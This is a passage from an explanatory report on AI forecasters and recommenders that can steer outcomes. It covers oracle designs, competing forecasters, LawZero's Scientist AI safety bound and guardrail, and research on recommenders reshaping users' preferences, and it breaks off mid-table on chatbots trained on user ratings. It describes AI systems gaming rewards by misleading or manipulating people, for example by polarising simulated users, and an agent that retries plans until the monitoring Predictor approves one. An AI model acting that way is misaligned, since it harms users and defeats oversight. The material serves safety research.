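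But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it would have helped, and they die sooner than before. This widens the difference in survival between the two groups, so the model becomes better at telling them apart and would look like a success to anyone who checked only its accuracy.

Doctors sometimes withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome. The patient then dies, so the prediction appears correct even if the patient would have recovered on life support. In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) are concerned about the death itself and also about medical knowledge, since doctors cannot learn from an error that their own response has hidden.

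But people often want a forecast to change the outcome. Perdomo calls influence "a feature, not a bug", because the purpose of predicting heart disease is to prevent it. He shows that developers can always find forecasts that match events on average, however people react, but that these can be the least informative forecasts. In his example, the event's probability is always one percentage point closer to 50% than the forecast. Forecasting about 50% matches events on average but has a mean squared error of about 0.25, the highest possible in this example. Forecasting 0% or 100% cuts the error to 0.01.

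The two extreme forecasts in this example are equally accurate, even though one makes the event nearly impossible and the other makes it nearly certain. Rewarding accuracy alone therefore favors neither forecast, whether the event is a recovery or a death. Developers who want the forecasts to influence events for the better must specify which outcomes they prefer and reward the AI for bringing them about. That would make the AI goal-directed, even though it still only makes forecasts.

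### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which gains nothing from influencing its readers. Each time someone asks it a question, there is a small chance that the software hides the answer from everyone. This is called an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle receives a reward of zero and its task ends before anyone reads the answer. The reward is:

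*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the quantity it was asked about, and *S* is a proper scoring rule. *I* is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. The oracle is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer, so its best answer is an honest forecast of *F* in a world where nobody reads that answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits ranged from 0 to 25 when no forecast was published. If people saw a forecast, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network learned only from cases in which its forecast was erased. Its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the cases where people saw the forecast.

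Take a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast. The oracle correctly reports 6, people read it, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A forecast *x* that stayed true after publication would have to satisfy:

*x* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6*x*

This gives 0.4*x* = 4.2, so *x* = 10.5. Someone who knew the two percentages could work this out from the oracle's answer, but in real markets nobody knows them.

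The counterfactual oracle therefore cannot predict what will happen once people have its answer. This limitation matters less for warnings. If officials ask how bad an epidemic will get, they can learn what they need to prevent from a forecast for a world that received no warning. But the oracle is poorly suited to giving advice, because a plan's value can be seen only when someone reads it and carries it out. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if people test the treatment when the answer is erased.

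Questions must also have answers that a machine can check. Questions about the distant future are impractical to train on because their answers can't be scored until the event happens. If erasures happen 1% of the time, the oracle learns from one question in a hundred. When an answer is erased, people must do without one. If they ask a second oracle instead, the first will forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and that answer may have influenced events.

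*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids real erasures by having the AI plan as if its screen always stayed blank, so people get every answer. But the AI then has to predict a situation that never occurs in its data. Holtman suggests that it could learn from times when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question, which would tell people as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

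### Limiting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but restricts the answers to a short list they have approved in advance. For example, people might ask which share on a stock exchange will do best over the next week, with the companies on that exchange as the list. The oracle names one, people act on the answer, and at the end of the week the oracle receives a reward ranging from 1 if it named the best performer to 0 if it named the worst.

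The reward for one answer must not depend on anything that happens after that question is settled. Otherwise the oracle could gain from a series of answers that are harmless individually but steer people when combined. Splitting a question between two oracles carries the same risk. If each can give 32 answers, there are 1,024 possible pairs, and nobody has approved them all. People should check and score the first answer before asking for the second.

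Restricting the oracle to a short list of answers limits what it can tell people, but it does not remove the incentive to influence them. Suppose the newspaper's AI could only answer "run" or "no run", and earned a point for being right. A run follows 94.6% of the time after it answers "run" and 8.1% of the time after it answers "no run", so the two answers are right 94.6% and 91.9% of the time. The AI therefore scores higher on average by answering "run", which makes a run much more likely.

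For this reason, Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer would be the same whether or not the oracle answered. The bank question fails this test if the bank would probably have survived without a forecast. A question about which of two similar shares will rise more also fails if investors buy whichever one the oracle names. But people can't tell whether a question is safe to ask without some idea of how readers will react.

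The low-bandwidth oracle also cannot explain its answer or propose anything that its users have not thought of. But unlike the counterfactual oracle, it can recommend an action. For example, people could ask which of several research projects to fund, then fund its choice along with another picked at random. The oracle's reward would depend on how much better its project turned out than the random one. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this judgment to be entirely subjective. In that case, a project that merely impresses the judges could earn the oracle as much reward as one that succeeds.

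### Making forecasters compete

When a forecast affects the outcome only through one person's choice, that person can ask for a separate forecast for each option. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from Covid-19. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases is above 50%, and distancing always works. A high forecast then leads to few cases and a low one leads to many, so no single forecast can be right. But a pair of forecasts, many cases without distancing and few with it, is correct whatever the officials do.

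Forecasting each option separately gives the adviser a new reason to lie, because its forecasts can influence which option the person picks. Hudson retells an example by two computer scientists, Othman and Sandholm, in which the chance of a good result is 50% with the first option and 25% with the second. If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the person takes the first option, and the adviser's average logarithmic score is −0.69. If the adviser instead gives the first option only a 20% chance, she takes the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the adviser's score rises to −0.56. She gets the worse option and never finds out, because the false forecast was about the option she didn't take.

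Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards then always sum to zero. Choosing a more predictable option raises every forecaster's score equally, so it doesn't change the rewards, and a forecaster can get a positive reward only by being more accurate than the others.

In the example, suppose two forecasters both give the first option a 20% chance. The decision-maker takes the second option, and the forecasters score the same, so each ends up with zero. Now suppose one of them switches to the true figure of 50%. Under Hudson's simplest method, the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each option, so she takes the first. The honest forecaster averages −0.69 on it and the other −0.92, so the honest one is ahead by about 0.22. Either forecaster therefore gains by abandoning the shared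 lie, which makes it unstable.

Hudson proves that under this method, when no forecaster can gain by changing its report, the decision maker always takes the option she prefers and receives honest forecasts about it. He also proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so developers would have to deliberately make the forecasters compete.

He tested the idea on a small simulated problem with eight options and eight outcomes. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about whichever option the simulated user chose but less accurate about the options overall, and the user's results stopped improving early. When models competed, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. The training rewarded ordinary models for influencing the choice, so the experiment shows that competition can remove this incentive, but it doesn't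 measure how often the incentive arises in practice. The proofs also assume that all the forecasters have the same information, which may not be true of separately built systems.

Boeken and colleagues' method needs only one forecaster. It removes the reward for predictability by estimating how unpredictable the outcome was and correcting the score for it. This requires at least two observed results for each option that people take, all following the same forecast. A hospital could collect these from many similar patients, but an official deciding whether to close a particular school could not.

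Competition between forecasters makes forecasts reliable for the option that people choose, but gives only a weak incentive for honesty about the options they reject. People who want to know what would have happened under a rejected option must be willing to choose it some of the time. Hudson shows that they can limit this to options they would find acceptable.

The options also have to be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit but not what to order. A forecaster could still influence his choice of meal by predicting that he won't enjoy his lunch, which might lead him to order something cheap. The professor could add the dishes to his list of options, and Hudson shows that people can search even a very long list efficiently. The newspaper can't do the same for the bank run, because the outcome depends on thousands of depositors who each decide for themselves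 after reading the forecast.

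## Predictors trained to have no stake in the outcome

Counterfactual oracles and competing forecasters each remove one reward for influencing people. LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a predictor whose training is meant to contain no such rewards. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) set out the plan. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues turned that plan into a set of requirements and proved an upper limit, under certain assumptions, on the chance that training produces a dangerous system.

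They want to prevent *implicit agency*, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not show in a system's answers. They trace it to the two stages in which companies train language models. A model first learns to imitate human text and may pick up human drives from it, such as self-preservation. Further training rewards the model's answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

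Scientist AI would replace both stages. Its core is the Predictor, a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor is given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor *disinterested* because its training gives it no stake in the effects of its answers.

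### Separating claims from facts

Before training, software rewrites the data in a step called contextualization. It records direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems as facts. It records nearly everything else, with its source and date, as a *communication act*, an event in which someone said something. For example, a Flat Earth Society page with the false claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a true record that the society stated this in 2025.

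An ordinary language model learns to predict what the society would write next, whereas the Predictor has to explain why the society wrote what it did. For each recorded claim, training adds an unobserved variable for whether the claim itself is true, and the Predictor must give it a probability that fits the rest of the data. If hundreds of doctors and patients mention the same side effect of a drug, the hypothesis that the drug causes it explains all of their reports at once and is simpler than a separate explanation for each report.

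Bengio and colleagues expect factual explanations to win for this reason, but they treat this as an assumption that developers should test. They specify what the sorting software must do but don't supply an algorithm for it. If the software classified a false claim as a fact, the claim would enter the evidence unchallenged.

### Training towards a Bayesian posterior

A *Bayesian posterior* is the set of probabilities that results from starting with some initial probabilities, called the prior, and updating them on evidence:

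P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, which favours theories with shorter descriptions, and D_n is the dataset of *n* records. Nobody can compute P_n exactly for so many statements, so the Predictor, written *Q*, approximates it. The training error is zero only if *Q* gives the same probability as P_n for every question. On hard questions, a second component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor evaluates these, and the software averages over several sets of suggestions.

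Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if it depends on the prior and the data but not on what the answer will cause. An honest answer can still be wrong, because misleading data make P_n misleading, and a perfectly trained Predictor would reproduce the error.

### Withholding an answer

Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, decides whether to release the Predictor's answer. It first asks the Predictor how likely some harm would be if the user received the answer, and how likely it would be if the user received nothing. The designers specify the harm in advance. If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, the Scaffold returns the word "noprediction" instead. (The log-odds of a probability *p* are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*).)

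In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor assigns a 55% chance that the steps would work, but the user doesn't receive this figure because the Predictor also assigns a 30% chance that releasing it would cause one of the specified harms. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the figure would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, an increase of 3.7 in log-odds.

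### Learning without feedback from the world

In *consequence-invariant training*, developers do not reward, penalise, rank or select any candidate Predictor for what its answers cause after people receive them. The newspaper's AI could raise its score by making a bank run more predictable, but the Predictor's training score depends on a fixed set of records that its answers cannot change.

Consequence-invariant training rules out reinforcement learning on real-world effects, in which developers let a system act, observe what happens, and strengthen whatever behaviour led to a higher reward. If developers rewarded a forecasting system whenever hospital admissions fell, it could earn the reward by issuing alarming forecasts that kept sick people at home. Consequence-invariant training would penalise those forecasts for departing from the evidence, regardless of their effect on admissions.

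The requirement also forbids developers from choosing between saved versions of the Predictor based on which version's forecasts came true after release. They may add events from after the release to a later dataset and train a new Predictor to explain them. But a rule about training code cannot fully prevent the selection by developers and markets that Hudson warned of, since customers may still stop using a Predictor after several bad forecasts.

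The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers without being rewarded for those effects. When several forecasts would each stay correct after release, the Scaffold chooses between them using written criteria that people can audit. In the bank-run example, it could announce a 10% chance of a run instead of 90% because fewer people would be harmed. The preference for saving the bank would be written in readable code, where people could dispute it.

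Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance mathematically, as a symmetry. If a relabelling of future events leaves the past and the prior unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled copy alike. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the Predictor's forecasts affect each step. Left and right are interchangeable under the prior. A Predictor that respects this symmetry cannot steer the marker towards a spot on the right from both sides, because it would have to pull equally towards the matching spot on the left. But it could steer the marker to the centre, which stays in the same place when left and right are swapped. The symmetry therefore rules out only some hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is hard to verify by observing a system's behaviour.

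### The safety bound

Training would never match P_n exactly, and the remaining errors might happen to serve a harmful end. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. They group all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, each containing Predictors with about the same training error. Their theorem states that at every step of training:

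Probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band before training, when the network's internal numbers are still random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. For example, if at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous Predictor after training is at most one in a million.

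The bound holds because training multiplies the dangerous share of each band by at most C_bad, and no band started with a share above R_shell. The overall probability is an average across the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

The only difficulty is therefore showing that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says the chance of a dangerous system is extremely small under stated conditions, but nobody has quantified it.

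### Whether dangerous Predictors are rare

The case for a small R_shell assumes that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If one Predictor in 100 made the necessary error on any given reply, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this calculation only to illustrate scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

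A more detailed version of their argument treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with one dimension for each question. In the simplest case, every direction is equally likely. If 100 out of a million questions matter for some harm, those 100 account for 0.01% of the total squared error on average. By their formula, the chance that those questions account for even 1% is below 10^−7,800.

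But neural networks don't make errors in random directions. A network uses the same internal numbers to answer every question, so one flaw can produce thousands of related errors. If one Predictor in 100,000 underestimated every harm that builds up slowly, and this was enough to let the chatbot's replies through, R_shell would be at least one in 100,000, even if nothing in the network planned the harm.

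The guardrail can also fail in a simpler way. A Predictor might be accurate about chemistry but fail to account for the effects of its own answers. It would then give the same probability of harm whether or not the user received the toxin figure. Because the Scaffold uses only the difference between those two probabilities, it would release the figure. The theorem defines danger by results, so this Predictor counts as dangerous if enough harm follows.

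Bengio and colleagues partly address such flaws by requiring that a substantial share of the training questions concern harm. A Predictor that got these questions wrong would have a higher training error, which should make it rarer in the low-error bands. But this need not lower R_shell, which is the largest share in any band, including those with high error. They also derive a sharper bound for each band separately, and acknowledge that it can fail if harmful errors lie in directions along which networks vary a lot without much change in training error. Whether they do has to be tested on real networks, because it can't be determined from the size of the space.

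### Whether training could favour them by accident

The argument that C_bad is small depends on consequence-invariance. If training never rewards a Predictor for causing harm, it doesn't directly select for harmful Predictors. It could still select for them indirectly, by selecting for some other property that dangerous Predictors tend to share. Bengio and colleagues accept this and assume only that the effect has a limit.

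This might happen, for example, because networks often learn simple rules before the exceptions. "Publishing information does no harm" is a simple rule that fits most cases. Suppose one random network in a billion followed it closely enough to be dangerous, but one half-trained network in ten did. C_bad would then be at least 100 million in the band where this happened, even though nobody had rewarded harm. Further training should correct the rule, but the theorem is supposed to hold at every step of training.

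Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such accidents by checking whether, among Predictors with similar training error, the signals that guide training also predict which ones are dangerous. If they do, C_bad may be large.

Bengio and colleagues also offer a weaker result that doesn't require C_bad to be small. As training error approaches zero, the Predictor approaches P_n, so the system becomes as safe as one that used P_n itself. But even P_n with a guardrail may not be safe enough, because the guardrail checks one answer at a time and small risks can add up. If 1,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.009, a threshold of 0.01 would let them all through. If the increases added together, the odds of harm would rise by a factor of about 8,000. Bengio and colleagues say that developers must check whether the guardrail is enough for each harm and each use separately.

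### Knowledge that never reaches the answer

A network may contain information that its answers leave out. For instance, the Predictor's internal activity might distinguish a dangerous action from a safe one while its answer gives both a low probability of harm. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*.

The Explainer is a partial remedy because it has to state the intermediate steps in ordinary language. The Predictor gives each step a probability, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A false reassurance would therefore need a series of false steps that were consistent with each other and with the answers to related questions.

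This doesn't help with information that the network cannot put into words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully solved that problem. They argue that a hidden planner inside the network could do serious harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and that the safety bound covers such patterns whatever their cause. That is correct, but the protection against hidden knowledge then also depends on C_bad and R_shell being small, and a hidden planner is one of the shared causes that could produce thousands of matching errors.

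### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument addresses only the risk that the Predictor behaves as if it had hidden goals. It does not cover people who deliberately misuse honest answers, isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also leave out interactions among several Predictors and questions designed to fool them. They assume nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the result.

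The theorem also measures danger by P_n instead of by what would actually happen. If the data contained no sign that a chemical was poisonous, a Predictor that labelled it harmless would count as safe. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish whether P_n reflects the relevant hazards.

### Putting the Predictor inside an agent

Bengio and colleagues say that separate components can do the predicting and the acting in an agent built around the Predictor. The Predictor only estimates probabilities, while the Scaffold can search databases, run code or pursue a task under rules that people can inspect. This is their answer to the concern that such an agent defeats the purpose of the design because it would pursue goals again.

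*AI SAFETY* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Other software would compare these estimates with preset limits and allow the patch, block it or ask a person.

The guarantee about the Predictor still holds in this arrangement. It describes what training produces, and connecting a trained network to other software does not change how developers trained it. The guarantee would no longer hold if developers then trained the Predictor on the results of the agent's actions, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge.

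But a safe Predictor does not make the whole agent safe, because the agent can find the Predictor's random mistakes as it searches for a plan. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, at random. The safety argument sets aside isolated mistakes like these because they are unlikely to add up to a disaster by chance. An agent that tried 10,000 variants of a harmful plan would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. It would only need to keep revising its plan until a version passed, even if it did not intend to deceive the Predictor.

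Withholding a response is also a less reliable safeguard for an agent. The guardrail depends on withholding being the cautious choice, as it often is when a user asks a question. But an agent that has shut down half of a hospital's computers for an update may do more harm by stopping than by continuing. Bengio and colleagues say that agents need a cautious fallback for such cases but leave its design to future work.

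Lu and Bengio would supplement the Predictor with limits on the agent's permissions, independent checks, human approval for some decisions, and monitoring that the agent cannot detect or alter. These controls address the gap, but the safety bound does not measure how well they work.

The gap matters because LawZero intends to use the Predictor in this way first. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a promotional article from November 2026, says the Predictor will initially monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that are too likely to cause harm. If software carries out whatever the Predictor does not flag, the two together form a system that acts, even though the Predictor only makes forecasts.

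### Evidence so far

As of late 2026, there were no known experimental results from a trained Predictor, and Bengio and colleagues report none. LawZero's research list in late November included one experimental paper, which tests whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. The list may have been out of date, since it omitted the June paper on the Predictor.

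In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant.

Bengio and colleagues propose training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Even if none of 3,000 Predictors drawn at random from one band of training error were dangerous, researchers could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in 1,000 Predictors in that band are dangerous.

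## Recommender systems and the shaping of preferences

Companies often train recommender systems by rewarding them for what people do after seeing the recommendations, which consequence-invariant training would forbid. These systems are probably the most widely used advisers in the world. A quarter of US adults get their news mainly from social media, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. A feed changes people's tastes in ways they don't choose, even though they choose what to open.

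Warnings that recommender systems shape people's preferences often combine claims that need different evidence. Training can give a recommender an incentive to change people's tastes even if the system never learns to do so, and mathematics or a simulation is enough to show that the incentive exists. Showing that a deployed system acts on the incentive is harder, because it requires comparing the system's suggestions with those of a system trained without it. People's attitudes can also change when the training did not favour changing them, and experiments on real users can detect this without showing why it happened.

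### How a longer horizon creates the incentive

Suppose a feed can show a viewer posts that match her present taste or provocative posts that she mostly skips. A matching post earns the system 0.6 points on average and a provocative one earns 0.4. After three provocative posts, however, her taste has changed, and from then on each provocative post earns 0.9. Over *n* posts, where *n* is at least 3, the two feeds earn:

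Matching feed: 0.6*n*

Provocative feed: 3 × 0.4 + 0.9(*n* − 3) = 0.9*n* − 1.5

| Posts counted | Matching feed | Provocative feed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 18.0 | 25.5 |

The provocative feed earns more points when the total covers more than five posts. The developers have only lengthened the period over which they add up the points. The points still measure the same thing, and nobody has asked the system to change the viewer.

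Developers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor *γ* for each step of delay. If the series of posts never ends, the provocative feed has the higher discounted reward when 0.4 + 0.5*γ*³ > 0.6, or when *γ* is above about 0.74. Discounting each step by more than about a quarter would therefore remove the incentive in this example, but it would also remove much of the benefit of planning ahead.

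The example treats the viewer's taste as part of the state, the conditions that an action can change and that later rewards depend on. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) argue in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that any realistic model of the problem has to do this. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The software has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to open an article on federal politics. Their hidden interests affect what they click on next, and what they read can change those interests.

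Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender manipulating people's opinions to raise its later reward. Tampering is "learnable" if the system has an incentive to do it, meaning that it can increase its expected reward by changing what a person thinks. The system "exploits" tampering if it acts on that incentive, meaning that in at least one situation its recommendation differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

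### Incentives that a short horizon hides

An obvious remedy is to reward the system only for the next click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how reliable this is in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a learning system changes its own future inputs, as a recommender does when it changes its users or drives some of them away. In the paper's terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable enough system to learn that behaviour, and *pursued* if the system behaves that way. Rewarding only the next click leaves the incentive to change users present but is supposed to keep it from being revealed.

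In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating subtracted half a point immediately and added a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues rewarded the program only for the current step, so it should have learned not to cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost always learned not to.

They then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The programs now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations, although the reward was the same. A copy that had cooperated one step earlier was receiving the benefit when the software compared scores, so cooperative copies survived. Hudson warned that developers could unintentionally select forecasters for influence in this way. A company that tries several versions of a feed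 for a month and keeps the most engaging one may also be selecting for influence, even if it trained each version only to win the next click.

The program sometimes learned to cooperate without selection between copies. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action leads to, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, even though it counted only immediate reward. Because the program usually repeated its last choice, it tended to be cooperating when it received the benefit of having just cooperated, and the method credited that benefit to the current choice instead of the previous one.

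Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing an article increases a user's interest in similar ones, so some change in taste was inevitable, and they measured whether population-based training increased it. This training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more. Between systems of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker systems could not find the opportunity to change users' interests.

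The proposed remedy was to keep moving each learner between copies of the environment so that it would not benefit from its own earlier choices. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### A simulated political feed

Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a system with a long horizon would exploit tampering. Their simulated recommender showed each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There were five types of user; strongly left-wing users, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Seeing a post from the opposing side raised users' chance of later clicking on posts from their own side, to a maximum of 75%. This rule simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

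The recommender, trained by Q-learning, learned a strategy with three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it showed left-wing users mostly left-wing and centrist material, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half these users had moved further left, and it showed them left-wing posts. Right-wing users got the reverse, and centrists, whom it could not usefully polarise, got posts that suited their original taste. The same phases appeared with kinds of user that were not included in training.

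A much simpler program earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for ten posts and then sticking with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though a cruder one earned about as much reward. The simple program may have owed part of its reward to polarising people by accident, since about three of its ten random posts would have come from the opposing side. The result therefore may not show that a platform could give up manipulation without losing much reward.

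This evidence comes from a simulation, which Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge is far simpler than a real platform. It shows that a standard learning method can find and exploit a weakness in people's opinions if one exists. The simulation does not establish how strongly real users react to opposing posts, or whether a commercial system would discover such a weakness.

### Choosing which shifts are safe

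*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies estimate a recommender's effect on people's preferences before releasing it. A company already has records of the lists it showed people and what they picked. A neural network trained on these records learns to infer the preferences that would explain each person's next choice. The company can then simulate a new recommender by letting it show a list, predicting the person's choice, adding that choice to their history and repeating. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, since nobody observes preferences directly.

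The company must also decide which changes are unwanted. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes and instead list a few *safe shifts*, which they trust not to be especially harmful. They flag a recommender if its effects are far from those. To measure the distance, they take the items a person picked and compare how much she valued them with how much she would have valued them if her preferences had shifted safely:

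*D* = sum over time of [value under actual preferences − value under safe preferences]

Carroll and colleagues use two baselines for safety: the person's initial preferences, and the preferences she would have developed with a feed of randomly chosen items, which they call "natural preference shifts". During training, the recommender is rewarded for value under her actual preferences and under each baseline.

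In the earlier example, suppose each post also earns what it would have earned under the viewer's initial taste. A matching post is then worth 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. A provocative post is worth 0.8 at first and 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 once her taste has changed, so the provocative feed needs more than 15 posts to earn more in total, instead of more than five. If we also add the random-feed baseline and assume that random posts would have left her taste unchanged, a matching post is worth 1.8 and a provocative one at most 1.7, which removes the incentive to change her taste.

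Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the average total value per user for each system. All the systems were trained directly on these users.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
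| Short horizon, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system produced the most engagement and drove users towards a single region of possible tastes. The short-horizon system pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly. With the penalty, the long-horizon system kept users' tastes much closer to both baselines.

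Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept. The penalised systems' improvement on the baselines is also to be expected, since they were trained on those same measures. A more practical concern is that the learned model of users overrated the system that most needed flagging. It estimated a combined score of 7.17 for an unpenalised long-horizon system trained in simulation, whose true score was 3.36, though it still ranked that system below the penalised one. Carroll and colleagues also chose conditions in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, so their results don't indicate how often real ones do.

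Neither baseline clearly separates harm from ordinary change. If harm is measured against initial preferences, a viewer who learns to enjoy jazz counts as harmed. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a similar objection to rewarding a recommender according to a fixed model of each person's tastes. Such a system would keep hiding political articles from someone who had become interested in politics on her own.

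A random feed is not neutral either, because it reflects whatever people have posted. If most of the available posts were provocative, random exposure might itself change the viewer's taste, and the baseline would then reward the provocative feed it was meant to penalise. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a person with a version of herself who could see everything available and fully control how her preferences developed. They use the random feed as an approximation because no company can collect data on such a person.

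Krueger and colleagues would rather remove a system's incentive to change people's preferences than reward it for preserving them. A system rewarded for keeping people as they are might also keep good arguments away from them. Removing the incentive avoids having to choose which preferences to preserve, but their experiments show that a change in training can easily bring the incentive back.

### Consent to changing

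People often want their tastes to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) objects that Carroll and colleagues' penalty ignores this. A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, as when someone enjoys a film and wishes she didn't, or dislikes exercise and wishes she liked it. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe site that gave him the taste would benefit him, however far it moved him from any baseline.

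Clicks alone don't show whether a user welcomes a change in her preferences. A viewer who opens 90% of the angry political posts she sees may be glad of her new interest or may be trying to give it up, and her record would be the same either way. Ashton and Franklin therefore want recommenders to learn meta-preferences as well, which are people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, a site could show a user its inference that she likes 1970s musicals, and she could reply that this was a passing mood. People also care about how their preferences change, and may welcome a taste they acquired through study but resent the same taste if someone induced it in them.

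Their boldest suggestion is that a recommender should predict how an item would change a person and ask her permission before showing it. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content. If the feed asked, the viewer would make the final decision about whether to let her taste change, as well as whether to watch the video, so the feed would be advising her on both.

But tastes usually change over many posts, so refusing any single post may make no difference. People would probably have to consent to a direction of change, such as more cycling and less politics, which they could set once and revise. The site would also need to predict its own influence reliably, and Carroll and colleagues' method is only a first attempt at this.

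Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also influence the viewer's meta-preferences. If the system first persuaded her that angry posts made her a better citizen, she would consent to seeing more of them. Ashton and Franklin say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them.

### Chatbots trained on their users' approval

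A chatbot that gives personal advice can have a similar incentive if its developers train it on users' ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated Llama's answers. In each round, the researchers trained Llama to answer more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones. They generated about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

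| Situation | What the simulated user rated highly | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
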